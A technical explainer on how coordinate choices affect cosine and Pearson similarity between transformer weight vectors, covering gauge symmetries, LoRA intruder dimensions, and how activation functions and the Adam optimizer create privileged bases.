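# How the choice of coordinates changes correlations measured between neural network weights

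## Weight vectors and the numbers used to compare them

A trained neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many weights group naturally into vectors, such as the list of all the weights that feed one neuron. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network computes its outputs, often measure how alike two such vectors are with a single number between −1 and +1. The standard choices are cosine similarity and the Pearson correlation coefficient, which people often treat as nearly the same thing.

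Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation can have opposite signs for the same pair of vectors. For u = (3, 2, 1) and v = (1, 2, 3), the cosine similarity is +0.71, which most people would read as fairly strong agreement, but the Pearson correlation is −1. Both figures are correct. The difference matters because analysts use the sign to interpret what a neuron does. A neuron looks like an amplifier if the vector that drives it resembles the vector it outputs, and like an eraser if the similarity between them is negative.

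### Where the vectors come from

Most of the vectors in this report come from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and every layer then adds its output to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the result, called the residual stream, as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its width d ranges from hundreds of coordinates in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

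Some layers, the attention layers, move information between tokens. The others are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one token at a time and consist of many neurons side by side. Leaving out biases and the normalisation step that comes first, a simple MLP neuron does this to the residual stream x:

$$x \;\to\; x + \phi(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\, w_{\text{out}}$$

The dot product of x with the reading vector $w_{\text{in}}$ measures how large x's component is along $w_{\text{in}}$. A nonlinear function φ turns this measurement into an activation. The neuron then multiplies its writing vector $w_{\text{out}}$ by the activation and adds the result to the stream. Many recent models have gated neurons, which have two reading vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$, and one writing vector. The activation of a gated neuron is $\phi(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$.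 *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) studied these neurons in 12 language models.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each token therefore has its own vector of width d in this matrix, and the dot product of that vector with a neuron's writing vector roughly indicates whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the token.

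Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have tried to get around this with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on recorded activations of the first. An SAE approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \;\approx\; b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \phi(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder (reading) vector of feature i, and $d_i$ is its decoder (writing) vector. These are much like a neuron's reading and writing vectors, but a neuron's writing vector changes the residual stream, whereas an SAE's decoder vector only helps to rebuild an existing activation. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant called a transcoder, which approximates a whole MLP layer, so its decoder vectors do represent additions to the stream. The dot product of one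 transcoder feature's decoder vector with a later feature's encoder vector gives a connection strength that doesn't depend on the input.

### Why look at weights at all

The more common way to study a neuron is to run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and look for a theme. Comparing weights requires no text. Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosines between each neuron's weight vectors in less than a minute per model, including one model with 352,256 neurons. Collecting the most strongly activating passages took them about 25 hours.

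Olah (2022) gave another argument for working from weights in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The volume of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension, so nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs, while the parameters are a finite description of the whole function. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) also argued for working from weights in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, partly because a text sample brings its own biases. Their method splits a neuron's weight vector into several more interpretable directions without running the model. The descriptions they built from those directions beat activation-based descriptions by a factor of two to three in head-to-head comparisons, although the language model that wrote the descriptions also saw some activating examples.

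Weights can also show structure that is not visible in activations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose top activations make it look like a plain detector of speech verbs. Some of its 86 nonzero input weights raise its activation on "said", "whispered" and "shouted", but others lower it on "thought" and "believed". In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argued that the parameters and nonlinearities do the computing, so an account in any other terms makes it hard to edit a model predictably or to say how it will behave on unfamiliar data. They split each weight matrix into a sum of pieces, each the outer product of two vectors, so the analyst again has one vector that reads and one that writes.

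One objection, which Olah raises in his own note, is that a parameter only means something once one understands the activations on either side of it. For example, many of the connection strengths between transcoder features never matter on real inputs, and the strengths can mislead for features that depend on context.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep only the connections that are statistical outliers, then run the model to check that the candidate tokens activate the feature. Gerstner and Schütze warn that two reading vectors with zero cosine similarity can still both respond to one concept. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1).

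### Dot product, cosine and Pearson correlation

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, $u \cdot v = \sum_i u_i v_i$. It is the operation that the network itself performs when a neuron reads from the stream. It grows with the lengths of the vectors, so it mixes up how well two vectors line up with how large they are. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \|u\| = \sqrt{u \cdot u}$$

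In the opening example, the dot product is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and both vectors have length √14, so their cosine is 10/14 = 0.71. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) applies the same formula to learned features, using the cosine between decoder vectors as its baseline for linking features at different points in a network.

Pearson correlation has one extra step. It first subtracts from each vector the mean of that vector's own coordinates, and then takes the cosine:

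$$r(u, v) = \cos(u - \bar{u}\mathbf{1},\; v - \bar{v}\mathbf{1}), \qquad \mathbf{1} = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

Both example vectors have mean 2. Subtracting it leaves (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which point in opposite directions, so r = −1.

Subtracting the mean coordinate removes a vector's component along the all-ones direction, as Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) explained for a different purpose in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. Most of the length of u and v lies along that direction, where they agree, so the subtraction leaves only the small part on which they disagree.

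If p and q stand for the cosines that u and v make with the all-ones direction, the two measures obey

$$r = \frac{\cos(u, v) - pq}{\sqrt{(1 - p^2)(1 - q^2)}}$$

Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009) proved an equivalent formula in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*. In the example, p = q = 0.926, so pq = 0.857. Any pair of vectors with these values of p and q has a negative Pearson correlation if its cosine is below 0.857, and the cosine in the example is 0.714.

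Rotating both vectors by a half turn about the first axis flips the signs of their second and third coordinates, giving (3, −2, −1) and (1, −2, −3). The dot product is still 10 and the lengths are still √14, so the cosine stays at 0.71, as it does under every rotation. The Pearson correlation changes from −1 to +0.91 because the vectors are now at different angles to the all-ones direction.

That would be harmless if the axes of the residual stream had meaning, but Elhage and colleagues argued that they generally don't, since one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. However, LayerNorm, the normalisation step in many transformers, itself removes the all-ones component of the residual stream before a layer reads it, so the all-ones direction is special by design in those models. RMSNorm, which the Llama models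 use, does not remove this component.

The difference between cosine and Pearson correlation depends on the vectors' mean coordinates. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, found that the means of common word vectors were so close to zero that the two measures gave practically the same results. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens through seven language models and measured the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones direction. The average angle was close to perpendicular in six of the models, between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees, but about 101.5 degrees in GPT-2 XL, a cosine of −0.20. For two vectors at that angle, pq is 0.04, so a positive cosine below 0.04 becomes a negative correlation. Gupta and colleagues measured activations, not weights, so it is safer to compute the means of the weight vectors being compared.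 Egghe and Leydesdorff likewise warned that one cannot know in advance how much the difference will matter.

Zhelezniak and colleagues justified using Pearson correlation by treating a vector's coordinates as repeated observations of one random quantity. The usual statistical interpretation of a correlation depends on this view, which is strange for a residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. Zhelezniak and colleagues also showed that a few outlying coordinates can distort both measures, and that rank correlation is often more robust. But ranks also depend on the choice of coordinates, so a rotation can change a rank correlation.

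Interpretability papers also use Pearson correlation to compare activations rather than weights. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) correlates a neuron's activation with the presence of a concept, summing over inputs rather than coordinates. Subtracting the mean in this calculation removes the neuron's average activation over the dataset and does not involve the all-ones direction of the residual stream. A paper that reports "the correlation between two neurons" may be using either calculation.

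### How large a cosine chance produces

The cosine between two independent random directions in d dimensions has a mean of exactly 0 and a variance of exactly 1/d (Thordsen and Schubert, 2020, *ABID*), so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore negligible in three dimensions but may not be in a wide network.

If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine equals the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is favoured over another, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values of the same size are equally likely, so the mean cosine is zero.

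| Dimension d | Standard deviation of a random cosine | Range that holds about 95% of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | −0.071 to +0.071 |
| 3072 | 0.018 | −0.035 to +0.035 |
| 4096 | 0.016 | −0.031 to +0.031 |

The smallest GPT-2 model has a residual stream of width 768 and 3072 neurons in each MLP layer, so the first two rows can both apply to it, depending on which vectors one compares. A cosine of 0.1 is 2.8 standard deviations from zero at width 768 and 5.5 at width 3072. The relationship is still weak in another sense, because only 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. For Pearson correlation, the baseline standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d-1}$ because subtracting the mean removes one dimension, but the difference is negligible at these widths.

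The more pairs a search covers, the larger a cosine must be to stand out from chance. Among 3072 random vectors of width 768 there are about 4.7 million pairs, and the largest cosine in absolute value is typically near 0.19.

Trained weight vectors don't point in random directions either. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, and vectors confined to fewer dimensions have larger cosines with one another. Thordsen and Schubert therefore estimate how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies by taking one over the mean squared cosine. If weight vectors spread evenly over only 100 dimensions of a 3072-dimensional space, their chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.018 if they spread evenly over all 3072. So $1/\sqrt{d}$ is best treated as a low estimate of the spread expected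 by chance, and shuffling the actual pairs gives a more realistic one.

### Three choices behind one number

Anyone who reports a similarity between two weight vectors has made three choices, often without stating them. The first is the choice of basis and inner product, meaning the axes that define the coordinates and the rule for computing lengths and angles. Replacing the ordinary dot product with another inner product can change the cosine between the same two vectors.

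An analyst can also decode two vectors before comparing them, multiplying each by the unembedding or some other matrix to get a list of vocabulary scores. The matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the similarity between the decoded vectors may differ from the similarity between the original ones.

The last choice is which vectors to pair. A neuron's reading vector pairs naturally with the same neuron's writing vector, but neuron 17 in one network has no obvious counterpart in a separately trained network. If the pairs are chosen by similarity, the best match among thousands of candidates will score fairly high even when the vectors are unrelated.

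## Working out which changes of coordinates leave the network unchanged

For any set of trained weights, there are other sets that compute exactly the same outputs. Changing one into another is a function-preserving transformation, which some papers call a gauge transformation. A quantity is invariant if these transformations leave its value unchanged, and coordinate-dependent otherwise. A coordinate-dependent similarity score depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such a score describes the parameters and not the function they compute.

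Whether the cosine between two vectors is invariant depends on where they are in the network, because the transformations that leave the network unchanged differ between neurons, attention heads and the residual stream.

### The rule for reading and writing vectors

Suppose we replace an activation vector x everywhere by Dx, where D is an invertible matrix. A neuron with activation a and writing vector w used to add aw to x. Since D(x + aw) = Dx + a(Dw), it now has to add a(Dw), so its new writing vector is Dw.

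A reading vector r has to return the same number as before. We therefore need a new vector r′ with r′ · (Dx) = r · x for every x. The left side equals (Dᵀr′) · x, so Dᵀr′ = r, and r′ is r multiplied by the inverse transpose of D. Together:

$$w \to Dw, \qquad r \to D^{-\top} r, \qquad (D^{-\top} r)\cdot(Dw) = r^{\top} D^{-1} D\, w = r \cdot w$$

A change of basis doesn't change the dot product of a reading vector and a writing vector. The cosine has the same sign as the dot product, so an apparent amplifier can't become an apparent eraser. The size of the cosine can change, because the transformation changes the lengths of both vectors.

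Changing the basis multiplies two writing vectors w₁ and w₂ by D, so their dot product becomes w₁ᵀGw₂, where G = DᵀD, as Cain (2026) shows in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. The change of basis therefore has the same effect as changing the inner product. For two reading vectors, G⁻¹ replaces G.

For example, the matrix D = diag(1, 2) doubles the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged. It doubles the second entry of every writing vector and halves the second entry of every reading vector.

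| Pair | Before | After | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two writing vectors | (1, 1) and (1, −0.5) | (1, 2) and (1, −1) | 0.5 → −1 | +0.316 → −0.316 |
| Two reading vectors | (1, 1) and (1, −2) | (1, 0.5) and (1, −1) | −1 → 0.5 | −0.316 → +0.316 |
| A reading and a writing vector | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) and (1, 2) | 2 → 2 | 1 → 0.8 |

The two writing vectors have the same sign in the first coordinate and opposite signs in the second. Doubling the second coordinate of both vectors quadruples its negative contribution to their dot product, which then outweighs the positive contribution from the first.

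The distortion can be larger. For the reading and writing pair in the last row, diag(1, 10) lowers the cosine to 0.20 and diag(1, 100) lowers it to 0.02, while the product stays at 2. For two writing vectors that aren't multiples of each other, D can be chosen to give any cosine strictly between −1 and +1.

Yao and colleagues also proved that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting reading vectors into writing vectors that agrees with every choice of D is the one that sends everything to zero. Any other conversion requires choosing an inner product first. This is easy to overlook because both kinds of vector are stored as lists of d numbers. For example, researchers take the cosine between a linear probe, which is a reading vector fitted to predict some property from activations, and a steering vector, which they add to activations to change behaviour. That cosine depends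 on an inner product, even if it is unstated.

### Neurons, attention heads and low-rank updates

The derivation above assumed that only linear operations act on x. Most places in a transformer have a nonlinearity or a normalisation step nearby, which restricts the choice of D.

The activations of one MLP layer form a vector with one coordinate per neuron. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists the transformations that each transformer component permits. With the common GELU nonlinearity, one can only reorder the neurons, moving each neuron's reading vector, bias and writing vector together. Rotating the activations doesn't work because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating before it and rotating after it give different results. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, rules out rotations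 of gated neurons for the same reason, and also because the coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication in those neurons doesn't commute with a rotation.

ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, allows a bit more. It satisfies φ(cz) = cφ(z) for any positive c, so one can multiply a neuron's reading vector and bias by c and divide its writing vector by c. One can also split a ReLU neuron into two neurons that point in the same directions and share the work, which would change any count of "neurons with a high cosine". GELU neurons don't allow the rescaling. Gated neurons do, as Kim (2026) shows in *Same Function, Different Gradients*: multiplying $w_{\text{in}}$ by c and dividing $w_{\text{out}}$ by c changes nothing if $w_{\text{gate}}$ stays as it is. (A negative c also works, and flips the signs of both vectors.)

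When c is positive, rescaling changes the lengths of these vectors but not their directions, so every cosine stays the same. It does change the size, but not the sign, of the dot product between one neuron's writing vector and another neuron's reading vector. The lengths are therefore partly arbitrary, which is a reason to prefer cosines when comparing different neurons.

Attention heads allow a much wider range of coordinate changes. A head multiplies the residual stream at one token by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query q, and at another token by $W_K$ to get a key k. The attention score depends only on q · k, so we can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix Λ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of Λ without changing any score. This is the same rule as for reading and writing vectors, applied in the smaller space inside the head. A second pair of matrices, which computes what the head copies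 and where it writes the result, has the same freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) counts one invertible matrix for each pair in each head, plus any reordering of the heads.

So the cosine between two keys is as arbitrary as the cosine between the two writing vectors in the table. Yao and colleagues apply this point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. They don't dispute that the method works in practice, but they do dispute that the geometry of the keys explains why. They propose instead to measure the distance between two keys by how much the attention scores would change, on average over real queries, if one key replaced the other. This distance is invariant.

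Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, two coordinates at a time. In these models, Λ has to commute with those rotations. *GaugeQuant* considers only rotations and finds one free angle for each pair of coordinates, too few to be useful for compression. Yao and colleagues also allow stretching, which adds one free scale factor per pair. Unequal scale factors can change cosines, so key cosines still depend on the choice of coordinates, even though RoPE reduces the freedom in that choice. RoPE doesn't restrict the value and output matrices. When several query heads share one key head, they also have to share the transformation.

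These changes of coordinates do not affect the residual stream. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ takes two residual-stream vectors and returns an attention score. This product is the same for every Λ, and so is the subspace of the stream from which a head reads, so comparisons of these objects do not depend on the choice of Λ.

The same argument applies to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a weight matrix and learns an update to it as the product BA of two thin matrices. For any invertible matrix G of the right size, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged. Individual columns of B and rows of A therefore have no meaning by themselves, so comparisons should use the full updates BA.

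Training may produce only some of the coordinate choices that would leave a network unchanged. Kim found that balancing the sizes of the paired attention matrices in eight public checkpoints required scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so ordinary training had left them roughly balanced. This result covers only overall size, though. Some compression tools also deliberately rescale or rotate the weights of a finished model, so a downloaded checkpoint may have been changed in this way.

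### The residual stream

The residual stream would also allow any invertible D if layers read it directly, but they normalise it first. RMSNorm divides x by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Leaving the gains aside, here is what happens with D = diag(1, 2):

| Input x | Normalised x | Normalised Dx |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
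| (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.63, 1.26) |

For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the next layer receives what it received before, so its weights have to stay the same. But for (1, 1) it receives a different vector than before, so no fixed set of weights can correct for D on all three inputs.

The transformation works only if D multiplies the length of every x by the same factor. D must then be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection and a uniform rescaling, none of which changes the cosine between two vectors. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, uses the fact that rotating before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating after it. RMSNorm therefore doesn't rule out the rotations that Elhage and colleagues described.

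The learned gains complicate this, because a rotation mixes coordinates that have different gains. Sweeney (2026) proved in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains stay in the RMSNorm layers and differ between coordinates, the only rotations and reflections that leave the model unchanged are those that reorder coordinates, flip their signs, or both. The other rotations also leave the model unchanged after folding, which means multiplying the gains into the weight matrices that follow.

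Until the gains are folded into the reading vectors, the cosines between those vectors depend on how the gains are scaled, even if the stream's coordinates stay fixed. For example, doubling the gain on the second coordinate and halving the second entry of every reading vector that follows leaves the network's function unchanged. The same change flipped the sign of the cosine between the reading vectors (1, 1) and (1, −2).

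LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides. Theus and colleagues rewrite it as a centring step followed by RMSNorm. If the centring step stays in place, a rotation must also keep the all-ones direction fixed. Absorbing the centring into the matrices that write to the residual stream turns the model into an RMSNorm model, and then every rotation leaves the network's function unchanged.

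In LayerNorm models, one can also add any multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) to a writing vector without changing the output, because no layer reads the all-ones component of the stream. For example, the writing vectors (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) have a cosine of +0.71 but exactly opposite effects, because LayerNorm removes the component they share. One should therefore centre the vectors before comparing them, which makes the cosine equal to the Pearson correlation.

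In an RMSNorm model, the Pearson correlation is the less reliable of the two. The half turn that changes the same pair's correlation from −1 to +0.91 only flips the signs of two coordinates, and Sweeney's result shows that this leaves the network unchanged even with the gains in place.

For the residual stream of a single transformer, with gains and centring folded into the weights, the allowed transformations preserve every cosine, whether between two writing vectors, two reading vectors, or one of each. Cain concluded from the general rule that cosines between activations are arbitrary unless one first fixes the coordinates for a principled reason, but that derivation assumes the activation goes straight into a linear layer, with no normalisation step between. Cosines in the residual stream are therefore considerably safer to use than one would expect from the general argument. Invariance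 makes them well defined, but it doesn't establish that the ordinary dot product is the right inner product for a particular question.

### Fine-tuned copies and "intruder dimensions"

So far both vectors have come from the same network, so the same D acts on both. If they come from two different networks, we can transform one network and leave the other alone, and then even a permutation changes the cosines.

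A dispute about fine-tuning depends on which changes of coordinates leave the network unchanged. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared weight matrices before and after training on a new task. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pieces that each have an input direction (the right singular vector), an output direction (the left singular vector) and a strength (the singular value). For each of the ten left singular vectors with the largest singular values in a fine-tuned matrix, they found the highest cosine similarity to any left singular vector of the original matrix. If that similarity was below a threshold, they called the vector an intruder dimension.

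LoRA produced intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B, at least for updates of rank up to 256. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, almost never did, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. When Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the singular values of these dimensions, the model recovered much of its lost ability to predict text like its original training data and lost very little performance on the new task.

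Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) objected in *VeFA* that cosine similarity is unsuitable for this purpose. They gave an example with two hidden neurons, whose reading vectors are the rows of a weight matrix $W_1$. The first neuron has reading vector (1, 2) and output weight 5, and the second has reading vector (3, 4) and output weight 6.

Swapping the two neurons reverses the order of the rows of $W_1$ and of the output weights, and the network still computes 5φ(x₁ + 2x₂) + 6φ(3x₁ + 4x₂). But each left singular vector of $W_1$ has one entry per neuron, so the swap also reorders its entries. The leading vector changes from (0.40, 0.91) to (0.91, 0.40), and the best match between any old and any new left singular vector is only about 0.74.

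A value of 0.74 is close to the minimum in two dimensions, where the best match can never fall below 0.71 because every direction lies within 45 degrees of one of two perpendicular axes. The best match can be much lower in a wide layer. Among 4,096 perpendicular directions, the best match for a random direction is typically about 0.06. Shuffling the neurons of a layer that wide could make most of its leading singular vectors look like intruders without changing what the network does.

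The example doesn't apply to every matrix, however. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the right singular vectors of $W_1$, which are in the space of its inputs, or the left singular vectors of a matrix that writes to the residual stream.

Wang and colleagues propose a different definition, based on how much of a vector lies in the subspace spanned by the original matrix's leading singular vectors. Their own example shows that this quantity can change under permutations, although they describe it as invariant. The largest singular value of $W_1$ contributes 99.6% of the sum of the squared singular values, so a 99% cut-off keeps only the direction (0.40, 0.91). After the swap, the leading singular vector has 55% of its squared length along that direction. The quantity is invariant when both networks are permuted in the same way, but so is the cosine.

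A better reply to the objection is that a fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights, so the two share coordinates. Neuron 17 in the copy began as neuron 17 in the original, and there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to swap it with another. The results for full fine-tuning support this. If training had shuffled the neurons, fully fine-tuned models would have shown intruder dimensions too, but their singular vectors matched the original ones almost one to one.

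Sweeney tested the assumption more directly, by matching the residual-stream coordinates of related models according to their activations. Between models with a common base, 96.2% to 100% of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same index in the other model. All of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's coordinates matched this way with its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only 0.2% did with Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate training run. Wang and colleagues permute hidden neurons rather than residual-stream coordinates, so the evidence for neurons is less direct.

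Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a particular set of weights is a fact about those weights, but they ask anyone drawing a wider conclusion to show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs. Shuttleworth and colleagues did part of this when they found that the random seed used to initialise LoRA made no difference to the structure they observed. They also measured how the model behaved when they shrank singular values, so their evidence doesn't rest on cosines alone.

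The permutation example shows that the number of intruder dimensions doesn't depend only on the function a network computes. The count is still a reasonable measure of what fine-tuning did to a particular copy, as long as nobody has reordered or rotated that copy in the meantime.

### Which quantities are invariant

In every row of this table except the last, both vectors come from the same network. The gains and centring are folded into the weights. Inside an attention head, queries and keys count as reading and writing vectors. RoPE allows fewer transformations there, but it doesn't change the cosine entries in the attention-head column for heads with more than one pair of coordinates.

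| Quantity | Any invertible matrix (inside attention heads and low-rank updates) | Rotation (residual stream) | Permutation (GELU neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of a reading and a writing vector | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
| Sign of the cosine between a reading and a writing vector | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
| Size of the cosine between a reading and a writing vector | Not invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
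| Cosine between two writing vectors, or between two reading vectors | Not invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
| Length of a vector | Not invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
| Pearson correlation between two vectors | Not invariant | Not invariant, unless the rotation keeps the all-ones direction | Invariant |
| Number of dimensions that a set of vectors spans | Invariant | Invariant | Invariant |
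| Value at a particular numbered coordinate | Not invariant | Not invariant | Not invariant |
| Cosine between vectors from two networks, if only one network changes | Not invariant | Not invariant | Not invariant |

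## Deciding whether the neuron axes deserve special treatment

Many rotated versions of a transformer compute the same outputs, but training may be more likely to produce some of them than others. A basis is privileged when something in the architecture or training makes its axes differ from random directions. The values at individual coordinates can reveal something about the network if the axes are privileged, but otherwise a pattern across coordinates only reflects an arbitrary choice of basis.

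### Why activation functions create preferred axes

An MLP's activation function acts on each neuron separately. If two ReLU neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), they output (1, 0), which keeps the first signal and deletes the second. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0). ReLU doesn't change this vector, so rotating back recovers the original (1, −1). The network can remove one signal without changing the other only if the signals lie on separate neuron axes, so training may favor weights that put them there.

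Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this explanation by changing the directions along which the activation function acts. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with activation functions that apply tanh along chosen directions instead of the neuron axes. One model had 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions. To find out where the activations ended up, Bird took two of these directions at a time and swept a cone through a full circle in the plane containing them. At each angle θ, the measure is

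$$f(\theta) = \text{fraction of activation vectors } a \text{ with } \frac{a}{\|a\|} \cdot b(\theta) \ge \varepsilon$$

where b(θ) is the unit vector along the centre of the cone. With ε = 0.9, the cone extends 26 degrees from its centre.

If the activations were unrelated to the chosen directions, f would stay roughly constant. After training, f rose and fell as the cone passed those directions. It varied by around 90% of the dataset in some planes, but by close to zero in many others. The activations did not cluster around the neuron axes. Bird trained with gradient descent and momentum and left out normalisation, so the activation function was the only obvious source of preferred directions. This is good causal evidence, although it comes from very small networks.

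No activation function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so a large feature has no obvious reason to lie along an axis. If the feature pointed in a random direction in a stream of width $d$, it would add about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length to a typical coordinate. For a feature of length 20 in a stream of width 1280, that is about 0.56.

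### The outliers in the residual stream

Real language models don't look like this. Tim Dettmers reported that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with a residual stream of width 1280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a test batch.

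Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are:

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

The coordinates of a random direction behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Many papers subtract 3 and report the "excess kurtosis". The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to a few large values. If 1279 coordinates are normal draws with standard deviation 1 and the last has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

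The trained model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to them. This random-rotation control consists of rotating the activations or weights and recomputing the measure. Rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so if the measure falls, it depended on the axes.

They then tested several explanations for the outliers. LayerNorm's centring and gains depend on the axes, but they did not seem to be the cause, because a model with no centring and a single shared gain had tails at least as heavy. Rotating the weights of the finished model barely changed its loss, which suggests that the network did not benefit much from keeping large features in separate coordinates. It might have benefited because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes.

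Two more models were trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, to test whether precision mattered during training. One model used the same rotation throughout, so all its layers shared a basis that differed from the stream's. The other used a new rotation for every read and write. Both performed about as well as the original model, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. With the shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the basis that the layers used. With separate rotations, only small tails remained. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers use the same basis, and they don't seem necessary for good performance.

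Elhage and colleagues ended up suspecting the optimiser, Adam, but said that they hadn't conclusively shown it was responsible.

### How the optimiser can favour the axes

Adam divides the update to each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient component. For a gradient of (3, 1), Adam's step is a multiple of (1, 1), which is 27 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0) and Adam's step lies along it. Ordinary gradient descent takes the same step in both coordinate systems.

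In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) directly compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which the Anthropic study had not done. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each optimizer. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

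The dependence on axes also affects attention heads, whose query and key coordinates are even more arbitrary than those of the residual stream. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers that began with identical outputs but had different rotations inside their heads. With Adam, the two copies' outputs diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as those of copies that differed only by tiny random noise. By the end of training, their products $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ differed by 56% in relative size. With SGD, the rotated copies stayed as close as the noisy ones. Adam works the same way if the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, so it can favour the axes as a set without favouring any particular coordinate.

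Adam doesn't fully explain the outliers in larger models. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports outliers with every type of normalisation layer tested, including one with no learned gains, but far fewer after the normalisation layers were removed. Switching the optimiser to SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates computed from the gradients, also helped, lowering kurtosis in a 125-million-parameter model from 61.4 to 5.1 (the minimum on this version of the measure is 1). The paper attributes extreme outliers to an interaction between normalisation and optimisers such as Adam.

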